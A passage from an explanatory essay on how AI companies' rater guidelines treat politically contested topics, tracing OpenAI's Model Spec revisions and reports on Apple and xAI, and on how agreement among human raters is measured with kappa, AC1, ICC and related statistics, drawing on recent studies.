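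Guidelines can also list sensitive topics. In September 2025, Politico reported on guidelines that workers at TransPerfect, an Apple contractor in Barcelona, used to review answers from Apple's AI models. According to Politico, a March 2025 revision added diversity, equity and inclusion policies to the list of controversial subjects. Such a change can reverse a rating even if the rules stay the same. A rater who might have rewarded a plain endorsement of a company's diversity programme before the change would probably look for balance afterwards. Apple said that claims it had shifted its approach or policy were "completely false". The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a company can reclassify a topic and still regard its principles as unchanged.

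Guidelines can also define the disputed term. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that a training document for tutors working on xAI's chatbot Grok taught them to spot "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and described wokeness as having become "a breeding ground for bias". Some workers alleged that the training favoured right-wing views, and one said they seemed to be training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Musk's stated aim, however, announced in December 2023, was to move Grok closer to political neutrality.

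The document shows that the search for slant was lopsided, but it does not prove the workers' allegation about the finished model. Someone who checks answers for left-wing slant will find more of it than someone who checks for every kind of slant, and will miss right-wing slant. The model could therefore drift to the right even if each correction were fair.

Worked examples are often clearer than definitions. A safety guide from the data company Surge AI, which Inc. described in July 2025, used sample requests on subjects such as hate speech, violence and medical advice to show workers what a chatbot should and shouldn't answer. But a rater has to decide which example a new request most resembles. An essay in favour of fracking is close to OpenAI's fossil-fuel case. An essay claiming that carbon dioxide has no effect on the climate is also about fossil fuels, but it depends on a false statement,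 which the example doesn't cover.

Guideline writers can leave contested values to the rater's judgment, often without meaning to. OpenAI's 2022 rules tell the model to describe "some viewpoints" on a controversial topic, which leaves reviewers to decide how many views are enough and whose to include. On immigration, one reviewer might accept a paragraph for each of the two main American parties, while another might mark the same answer down for leaving out migrants' views. Without more detailed instructions, reviewers may fall back on their own opinions, as people given only a short definition of hate speech seemed to do in Röttger and colleagues' experiment with Twitter posts.

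### The Model Spec, from rater guidance to public standard

OpenAI wrote the May 2024 draft for researchers and raters. On controversial topics, it was stricter than the 2022 rules in one respect. The draft said the model shouldn't hold opinions of its own or try to win the user over. The model should use neutral language, give the strongest reasoning for each significant view, and explain how much support each one has. Under the heading "Don't try to change anyone's mind", the draft said the model should aim to "inform, not influence". It should still present facts that contradicted the user's belief, but acknowledge that the user could believe whatever they wanted.

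This would have been awkward to apply. If a user insisted that vaccines contained microchips, a rater would have to reward an answer both for stating the facts clearly and for not pressing them too hard.

In February 2025, in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company placed more weight on the freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". By October 2025 the rule on contested topics had become a sorting exercise. OpenAI (2025) separates questions by type:

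- For a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- For a matter of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat casually and respect the user's preference.
- For a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it "should generally present relevant context", including laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, "without taking a stance".
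- For a question about a fundamental violation of human rights, such as whether slavery should be legal, it should "clearly state these are wrong".

The last rule reverses the emphasis of the 2022 guidelines. Those stopped the model from arguing for slavery, but they also told it to describe viewpoints on controversial topics without taking sides. Under the 2025 text, an answer on slavery that only described viewpoints would fail.

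OpenAI also warned against false neutrality. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the correct answer is yes, not a survey of perspectives. The correct answer is also yes if a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war. This question closely resembles the one about the slur and the bomb that embarrassed the company in 2023.

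The rule on persuasion changed as well. In one example from the 2025 text, a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind. The model should list the benefits of taxes. Replying that it isn't there to convince the user counts as a violation, because the user asked for persuasion. A rater who had only the 2024 heading might easily have preferred that reply.

Later revisions mostly dealt with other matters. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe new principles for teenage users in December 2025, and clearer guidance in August 2026 on questions that rest on a false or unsupported premise. The August change is relevant to political prompts because many of them contain a disputed claim. For example, a rater comparing answers to "Why does the government hide the real crime figures?" has to decide whether a good answer first challenges the accusation.

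On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to a Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), the current rule on contested topics is that the model should stay objective by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to adopt a particular viewpoint, but it shouldn't adopt one because it has guessed what the user would like to hear.

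Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint was that many of the examples have answers that several considerations all support, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do when considerations conflict. The question about tall people, from the 2025 version, has the same fault. It shows that the rule against taking sides has a limit, but the answer in that case was already obvious.

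The Spec's intended audience has also changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes it as written mainly for people, and lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. Raters, who were among the intended readers in 2024, are not on the list. OpenAI also calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning it describes the behaviour the company wants and not how to produce it.

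Raters may therefore work from other documents that apply the Spec in more detail, as Project Lily's reviewers appear to do. A change in the Spec doesn't necessarily change those documents. OpenAI dropped most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style in the October 2026 revision. A month earlier, leaked guides had shown reviewers marking ChatGPT down for emojis and "AI-speak", and the revision doesn't show that they stopped.

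### One prompt under two policies

The October 2025 Spec includes a request for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. A rater might have two answers to compare. Answer A makes the argument, starting with rapid industrialisation, and notes that Stalin's regime was responsible for millions of deaths. Answer B explains what Stalin's admirers have said about industry and the war, attributes each point to them, and makes no argument of its own.

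Under the July 2022 guidelines, a reviewer would start by presuming that the model should write the argument. The reviewer would then check whether the request promotes ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life. Stalin's purges and forced collectivisation did, so the reviewer would probably apply the exception. Under that exception, the model may describe historical arguments but not argue in its own voice, so the reviewer would rank Answer B first.

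The October 2025 Spec says the model should generally present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks for them. OpenAI gives an answer very like A as the correct response to this prompt, and it treats an answer that offers historical information but declines to build the argument as a violation. Answer B is better than the violating answer because it contains the arguments, but it ranks below A because it still doesn't do what the user asked.

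The 2022 result is less certain than the 2025 one. A 2022 reviewer might decide that praising Stalin's leadership isn't the same as promoting his crimes, and so also rank A first. But if the 2022 reviewers did pick B, their choices would later train a model to go against the new policy. The data would record that B beat A, but not that the reason was a rule the company had since replaced, so someone would have to find such pairs and have people judge them again.

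### Is neutrality a value choice?

Critics of these rules often say that neutrality is itself a political position. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, accept a version of this claim. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, argue that no model can fully achieve it, and discuss how a model might approximate it.

OpenAI's documents are good evidence for the claim. The October 2025 rule depends on separating ordinary moral questions from fundamental violations of human rights. This distinction works for euthanasia and slavery, on which the Spec gives guidance, but it works badly for abortion. Many opponents of abortion believe that it violates a fundamental right to life, and many defenders believe that banning it violates a woman's fundamental right to control her body, so each side could claim the exception. A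 model that declines to take a stance treats abortion as an ordinary moral question, which neither side accepts.

The line between facts and values raises the same difficulty. The Verge asked in 2023 whether ChatGPT should put forward the discredited view that climate change is part of a natural cycle, just because a vocal group believes it, and whether OpenAI should be the one to separate misinformation from controversy. The Spec's answer is to describe significant views and give them attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". But a view's acceptance may not match the evidence for it, and acceptance depends on who is counted. A view of homosexuality that is marginal in the Netherlands may be the majority view in Uganda, so raters in the two countries could apply the sentence faithfully and rank the same responses differently.

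Refusing to discuss a polarising topic can favour a side. OpenAI calls such refusal "itself a form of agenda" because it leaves the status quo account unchallenged. Tone can also favour a side. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved answer is a cheerful yes, and an answer that dwells on the country's unfinished work for marginalised communities is a violation. The cheerful answer is probably what the user wanted, but it is also the more patriotic of the two.

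OpenAI says fairly openly that it believes forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and that an assistant should help people without shaping them. It acknowledges that this principle may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. Someone who thinks a wise adviser should steer people away from wrongdoing has no reason to consider the principle itself neutral.

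Neutrality can rest on values and still be meaningful. A judge is impartial because of a belief in fair trials, and that belief doesn't favour the plaintiff. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that a chatbot they both use should describe both positions fairly. Swapping the sides is one way to test whether a rule is neutral. If raters reward an unqualified argument for using more fossil fuels, they should reward an equally good unqualified argument for banning them. OpenAI's 2022 rule, as written, passes this test. The xAI document, as Business Insider described it, fails unless tutors had matching instructions about bias from the right.

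This reply is convincing for ordinary policy disputes, where both sides are well known and accept each other as legitimate opponents. It is weaker for other disputes, because a swap test needs two sides of comparable standing, and somebody has to decide that a dispute over tax rates has them and one over the shape of the Earth doesn't. The critics are therefore right that a value judgement is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every set of guidelines equally partisan.

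### Who makes these decisions?

At OpenAI, it is mostly staff who write contested values into the instructions. OpenAI says that any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, that dozens have contributed text, and that a broad group from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs approves the final version. The company reports that people can often agree once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to see where they differ.

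It also explains why it doesn't leave such matters to an intelligent model. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it can't determine which trade-offs to make between values. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the model would set the limits, and people would have no text to argue about.

This is a good argument for having written rules, but not for having employees write them. Employees from many departments can still have similar political opinions. The company also has its own interests. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, and a chatbot that never takes sides on abortion serves that goal whether or not it helps users.

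OpenAI leaves some of these choices to its customers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. In early 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a more personal version in which each user would write a few pages about their values and the model would act on them.

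The arrangement makes a rater's job harder, because the same answer can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. In an example from the October 2025 Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The correct answer is a firm no, with reasons. A balanced reply, which would normally be preferred, violates the Spec. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. The company has promised never to use hidden system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

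Public consultation could give a say to people who are neither staff nor customers. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that many decisions about defaults and limits should be made collectively, and that making them all itself would break the commitment in its charter to avoid an "undue concentration of power". It followed up in 2025 with a project called collective alignment, in which more than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible answers to value-laden prompts, much as paid raters do. OpenAI found that their preferences largely agreed with the Spec.

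According to OpenAI, the Spec of September 2025 included several improvements based on this input. They were clarifications of existing sections, including the one containing the rule on objectivity. The exercise was a consultation in which the company chose the prompts and decided which disagreements should lead to changes. A thousand people can show that a rule is unpopular, but they can't represent every country where people use ChatGPT, and a majority preference is a poor guide when a rule is meant to be fair to minorities.

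Governments have also begun to set terms for how models handle contested values. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that US federal agencies buy, not those that companies sell to the public. The order requires these models to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

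The order could influence raters' instructions well beyond federal purchases, because a company that sells one model to both the government and the public has an incentive to adjust its guidelines for everyone. The order is meant to prevent ideological bias but is itself one-sided, since it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and names no counterpart on the right. A rater who took that as a guide would look for bias in only one direction, much as Grok's tutors reportedly did.

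The order does favour openness in one way, by letting a vendor show compliance through disclosure of documents such as the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. OpenAI already publishes a specification. An agency would learn more about how the company treats a disputed question in practice from the more detailed guides its reviewers follow, but the order doesn't name rater guidelines among the documents to disclose.

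## How is agreement between raters measured?

Researchers measure agreement by giving several raters the same answers and comparing their judgements. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgement. With three or more raters, researchers average this share over every pair. If three raters choose between two answers and split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement for that case is one third.

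Raw agreement overstates how consistent raters are, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Two raters who choose between A and B by tossing a coin will agree in about half of all cases.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for guessing, uses this formula:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. The numerator of the fraction is how far the raters' actual agreement exceeds chance agreement, and the denominator is the largest possible excess.

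Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had experts compare pairs of research reports to produce training data. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. They had to pick one report, and the interface showed the two in random order, so each position should have won about half the time. Two people guessing would both pick the first report in a quarter of cases and both pick the second in another quarter. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and

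kappa = (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.43

The researchers' own calculation gave 0.428.

Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. In HealthBench, physicians marked whether a model's answer met a given criterion, as part of an evaluation. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Raw agreement was therefore about 77.5%, which looks better than 71.4%. But 77% of all the labels were "met". Two physicians who handed out labels at random at that rate would both say "met" in 59% of cases (0.77 × 0.77) and both say "not met" in 5% (0.23 × 0.23). Chance agreement is then about 0.65, and

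kappa = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

The physicians agreed more often than the people comparing reports, but their agreement was lower after correcting for chance. Their kappa of 0.36 is approximate because about 6% of cases had three to five graders, and the 22.5% disagreement rate counts any split among those graders as a disagreement. Counting pairs of physicians instead gives a disagreement rate of about 22.0% and a kappa of about 0.38, which is still lower than the kappa for the people comparing reports.

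This calculation requires knowing how often raters used each label. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, but not how many answers they marked as desirable. The table shows what that range would mean for different shares of answers marked desirable, assuming every clinician marked the same share.

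| Share of answers with the commoner label | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 85% | 0.75 | −0.14 | 0.10 |

If the labels were balanced, the clinicians' judgements would be about as consistent as those of the experts who compared reports. If 85% of the answers had the same label, the clinicians' agreement would be little better than chance, or worse.

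### When nearly every label is the same

Kappa can give odd results when raters almost always give the same label. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests how well AI assistants identify when a user's remembered preference should affect an answer. Two people independently checked 200 pairs of invented situations and the replies written for them. They were checking test material rather than ranking a model's answers, but kappa is calculated the same way.

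| What the two people judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user's preference still valid? | 100% | undefined |
| Do the two situations make a properly controlled pair? | 99.5% | 0 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is this reply acceptable? | 87.72% | 0.728 |

On the first question, both people answered yes all 400 times. This makes chance agreement 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. On the second, one person accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of pairs. Someone who accepts everything would match the other person at that rate whatever the pairs contain, so chance agreement is also 99.5% and kappa is zero.

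On the third question, one person rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They agreed in 97.75% of cases, almost exactly the 97.77% expected by chance. They both considered nearly all the requests fine, but the sample contained too few bad requests to show whether they could recognise one.

Any chance-corrected statistic, including Krippendorff's alpha, is negative when raters agree less often than chance predicts. A value just below zero, as here, usually means that their judgements are unrelated. A strongly negative value suggests that raters are applying opposite rules, as when one believes that 1 is the best score on the scale and another believes it is the worst.

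Gwet's AC1 handles lopsided labels by estimating chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters guess only on difficult cases, so if they nearly always choose one label, most cases were probably easy. With two labels, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of judgements with one of the labels. For the natural-and-answerable question, chance agreement is 0.02 and AC1 is 0.98.

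When labels are balanced, AC1 and kappa are the same, so AC1 for the research reports would also be 0.43. In HealthBench, AC1 would be about 0.65 and kappa about 0.36 for the same ratings. AC1 is reasonable for judging how much to trust a typical label, but kappa is safer when the rare label matters most, as when physicians are looking for rare dangerous answers. Readers can calculate both if a company publishes raw agreement and the label counts.

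### Scores and larger panels

Other statistics cover larger groups of raters and judgements more detailed than a yes or no.

| Statistic | Data it suits |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters who sort the same cases into categories |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more ratings of each case, in categories, where the raters may differ from case to case |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps in the data, using categories, ordered scales or numbers |
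| Gwet's AC1 | Categories, especially when one is much more common than the rest |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Numerical scores, from single raters or averaged over a panel |

Cohen's and Fleiss's kappas differ little in practice. Cohen's uses each rater's own label frequencies to calculate chance agreement, while Fleiss's pools them. Lv and colleagues drew three experts for each comparison from a pool of 16, which suits Fleiss's version. When they averaged Cohen's kappa over pairs of experts instead, they got 0.412.

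Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. This lets it give partial credit for near misses, so on a scale from 1 to 7, scores of 6 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 6 and 1. Ordinary kappa treats both pairs the same, although a weighted version of Cohen's kappa also gives partial credit.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. Versions of the ICC differ in whether they count a rater's strictness as disagreement. If Rosa scores two answers 6 and 5 and a stricter colleague scores them 4 and 3, a version that measures only consistency treats this as full agreement, while one that measures absolute agreement counts the two-point gap against them.

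An ICC may describe a single rater or the average of a panel, and the panel's figure is always higher when raters agree at all, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If r is the ICC for one rater, the figure for the average of k raters is roughly

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers from language models. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967, and the ICC for all nine together was 0.996, as the formula predicts. But if the average correlation between pairs had been only 0.4, the ICC for all nine would still have been 0.86, so a high ICC for a group is little evidence that any one rater is reliable.

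Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of figure in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. Four trained psychology students rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how clearly chatbots recognised that a simulated user was becoming psychotic. Alpha was 0.761, and the ICC for the four students' combined rating was 0.948. By the formula, the ICC for one student would be about 0.82. The single-rater figure is the relevant one for a company that trains on one person's rating of each answer.

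Like kappa, the ICC can be low when scores barely vary, even if raters usually agree. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two AI graders scored messages from group discussions. On some measures they usually gave exactly the same score, yet the ICC was fairly low because both graders gave one particular score to most messages.

### What counts as good agreement?

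The most widely used terms for kappa values come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappas of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. On their scale, the research-report comparisons are moderate and the HealthBench ratings are fair. OpenAI also described its clinicians' reliability as "fair", but didn't explain the word. If it was using this scale, the 71–77% would fit a set of answers in which about three quarters had the same label.

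Other authorities use different thresholds. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Psychiatrists who tested the diagnostic manual DSM-5 were more lenient and, as Borgohain and Mariathas note, treated kappas of 0.60 to 0.79 as very good. The psychiatrists described the kappa of 0.28 for major depression as "questionable", although Landis and Koch would have called it fair.

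Fixed thresholds for agreement are a poor guide, even if everyone accepts the same ones, because agreement depends on which cases the raters see. Lv and colleagues removed weak reports and kept the two best for each question, because a model learns little from a comparison with an obvious winner. Including some terrible reports would have raised kappa without improving the experts' judgement, and would probably have made the training data less useful.

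Low agreement can also mean there is a problem with the instructions. Sterna and colleagues asked raters to flag the first time each chatbot told the user to end the conversation and see a professional. Alpha was only 0.17 because some raters counted any recommendation of treatment. The researchers then separated advice to seek professional help from advice to use the chatbot less or stop. Two coders applied the new definitions to a sample and reached kappas of 0.68 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The comparison isn't exact, since the original figure came from four raters, but the original definition caused at least some of the disagreement. A threshold is therefore most useful for showing when someone should read the disputed cases.

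### Does a rater agree with their earlier self?

These statistics usually compare one person's judgements with another's. They can also measure self-consistency by comparing a person's judgements of the same answers at different times. This is much rarer in preference data because a company has to pay for the same work twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own earlier choices. The researchers recruited people on Prolific to compare answers to questions they themselves had asked ChatGPT, and used these preferences to train and test a reward model. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", and 58.6% of the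 time when they had called it "slightly better".

These participants were ordinary users, and there were too few repeats to be sure that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Even so, 68% is low for people judging answers to their own questions, since they didn't have to guess what anyone else intended.

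Self-consistency limits how well two raters can agree. Suppose a rater has a settled preference between two answers but picks the wrong one 20% of the time through haste or distraction. That rater will give the same judgement twice 68% of the time, because both choices will be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both will be wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Two such raters with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. Disagreement between two raters is therefore weak evidence that they hold different views, unless someone has checked how consistent each rater is.

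Stability also depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Each repeat rating was within one point of the original. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality, though one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

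Some answers give raters almost no basis for a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. In 19.9% of 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call such scores "non-attitudes", which people give because the form requires a number.

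Another rater gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and later 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. Without a rule on controversial figures, a rater might take either view on different days.

A fluent written explanation isn't evidence that a rater's preference is firm or stable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person chose an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The experiment doesn't show that participants would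 have chosen differently a second time, since the page never let them compare the two answers again.

### Where the variation comes from

A single agreement figure doesn't show why ratings differ. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate three sources of unwanted variation in professional judgement:

- **Level noise** comes from some people being stricter than others overall. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, and their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.
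- **Pattern noise** comes from people reacting differently to particular cases. One physician may be hard on answers that hedge, and another on answers that omit a warning, even if both pass the same number overall.
- **Occasion noise** comes from the same person judging the same case differently at another time.

Borgohain and Mariathas used statistical modelling to divide the variation in HealthBench's labels by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, which corresponds to level noise. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. The researchers attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise and occasion noise together.

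This attribution overstates the noise. Their model had no separate term for the case (a particular answer judged on a particular criterion), so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers. When two physicians both label one answer as containing a necessary warning and another as lacking it, the labels vary across answers even though the physicians agree.

The disagreement rate allows a rough correction of the original 81.8%. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, so 22.0% disagreement gives a variance of 0.11. That is roughly 62% of the total variance, which is about 0.18 (0.77 × 0.23). Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 60% for pattern and occasion noise, so about 22 points of the original 81.8% are probably differences between answers that physicians recognised. The 38% of total variance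 that isn't disagreement is variation on which physicians agree, which is why it matches the kappa of 0.38 calculated from pairs.

Noise is still the larger part, and very little of it comes from differences in how strict the physicians are. Replacing the harshest and most lenient physicians would barely help. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Clearer criteria might reduce pattern noise, while averaging repeated judgements would reduce occasion noise. HealthBench can't show which would help more, because no physician judged the same case twice. Occasion noise could be substantial among experts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies showing atypia, or abnormal cells, gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

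### Agreeing and being wrong

Agreement and self-consistency measure reliability, which is whether repeated judgements give the same result. Validity is whether the judgements measure what they are supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. In the same way, ten raters who know nothing about tenancy law might all accept the email that gives every landlord 30 days to return a deposit, even if that deadline is wrong.

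In Lu and colleagues' test material, two checkers agreed almost perfectly on when a preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985. Yet both concluded that the original labels were the wrong way round in 16 of the 200 pairs. All 16 were pairs whose situations the researchers had rewritten before the check, so the rewriting may have changed the right answer. The kappa does not reflect this conflict with the original labels because it compares the checkers only with each other.

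Raters can also consistently apply a criterion in a way the company didn't intend. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. A rater who always rewards information will pass tests of self-consistency even if the company wanted emotional support. If all the raters share that interpretation, agreement between them will be high too. Finding the problem requires asking raters how they interpret the criteria, or comparing their ratings with outside evidence, such as the text of a law or a patient's outcome.

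## How far do experts agree when they follow the same instructions?

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score the same chatbot answers under the same rubric and interviewed them about how they applied it. Their scores agreed poorly, and the researchers concluded that the psychiatrists held incompatible ideas of good care. Other studies point to a more practical cause: the instructions and test cases leave out information raters need. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ratings made to evaluate models. The exception is a set of research report comparisons that experts made for training.

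### Three psychiatrists, one rubric

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The messages varied across three levels of severity and three of directness. For example, one user says outright that they are drinking far more than they used to, while another only hints that their after-work routine has become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, producing 360 answers.

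The psychiatrists had all trained in the United States and had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience. In a 90-minute calibration session, they went through the rubric, scored practice answers and discussed their differences. Each then scored all 360 answers alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Factor | A's average | B's average | C's average | ICC for one rater | Alpha |
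|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
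| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

No factor reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.30, and anything below 0.40 is poor on the scale the researchers used. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC, but only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

Agreement was worst on boundaries, which covers how clearly an answer explains the model's limits and advises professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. This consistent difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. The ICC is slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists weren't ranking the answers in opposite orders.

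A rater who gives nearly every answer a 2 on a factor has no preference between most pairs of answers on that factor, so much of the disagreement with A would disappear if both raters picked the better answer instead of giving scores. The low ICCs are therefore only a rough guide to how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed about which answer was better.

The three psychiatrists disagreed on every subject, and most on some of the most dangerous ones. Jafari and colleagues measured the average distance of each answer's three scores from their mean. It was 0.602 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, against 0.461 for ADHD. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 3 have an average distance of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 have an average distance of 0.67. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be chance,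 but it is only about a seventh of a point. The six most disputed answers all concerned suicide or self-harm.

### What the interviews add

In the interviews, A described first asking whether an answer could hurt someone. A generally passed answers that avoided direct harm, even if they did little else, which helps explain why A's scores were the highest overall. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe answer could be so cold that the person would close the chat. C stressed that an answer suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another. The researchers call these three approaches coherent and legitimate clinical philosophies.

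The interviews fit the boundary scores well. C reported giving a high mark only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how rarely it did. A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

The broader account is less secure. Each philosophy is based on one rater's description, given after the scoring was over, and Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed how fluently people can explain a choice they never made. The researchers also seem to have misread C's high harm scores as meaning that C saw more potential for harm than the others did. On their rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the answers as safer and less empathetic than the other two raters did. A psychiatrist can reasonably think an answer is both harmless and useless, but the paper attributes a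 different philosophy to C.

The rubric did not cover an answer that has no disclaimer, avoids diagnosis and recommends seeing a doctor. A 2 for boundaries meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 meant a clear statement of the model's role and advice to seek professional care when needed. C appears to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the advice to see a doctor. The lowest agreement in the study can therefore be explained by a clash of principles or by a missing rule.

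Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped. They argue that long discussion might produce conformity instead of independent professional judgement, and that settling the dispute would force someone to abandon a defensible view. This objection is strong if the aim is to find out what psychiatrists believe, but weaker for a company with prescriptive guidelines, which needs raters to apply one standard whether or not they would have chosen it.

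### How a narrower rubric raised agreement

Spring Health, an American mental health company, took a prescriptive approach in VERA-MH, an open-source test of how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. A language model plays the user, and an AI grader scores its whole conversation with the chatbot. To check whether the grader could be trusted, the company also had clinicians rate conversations.

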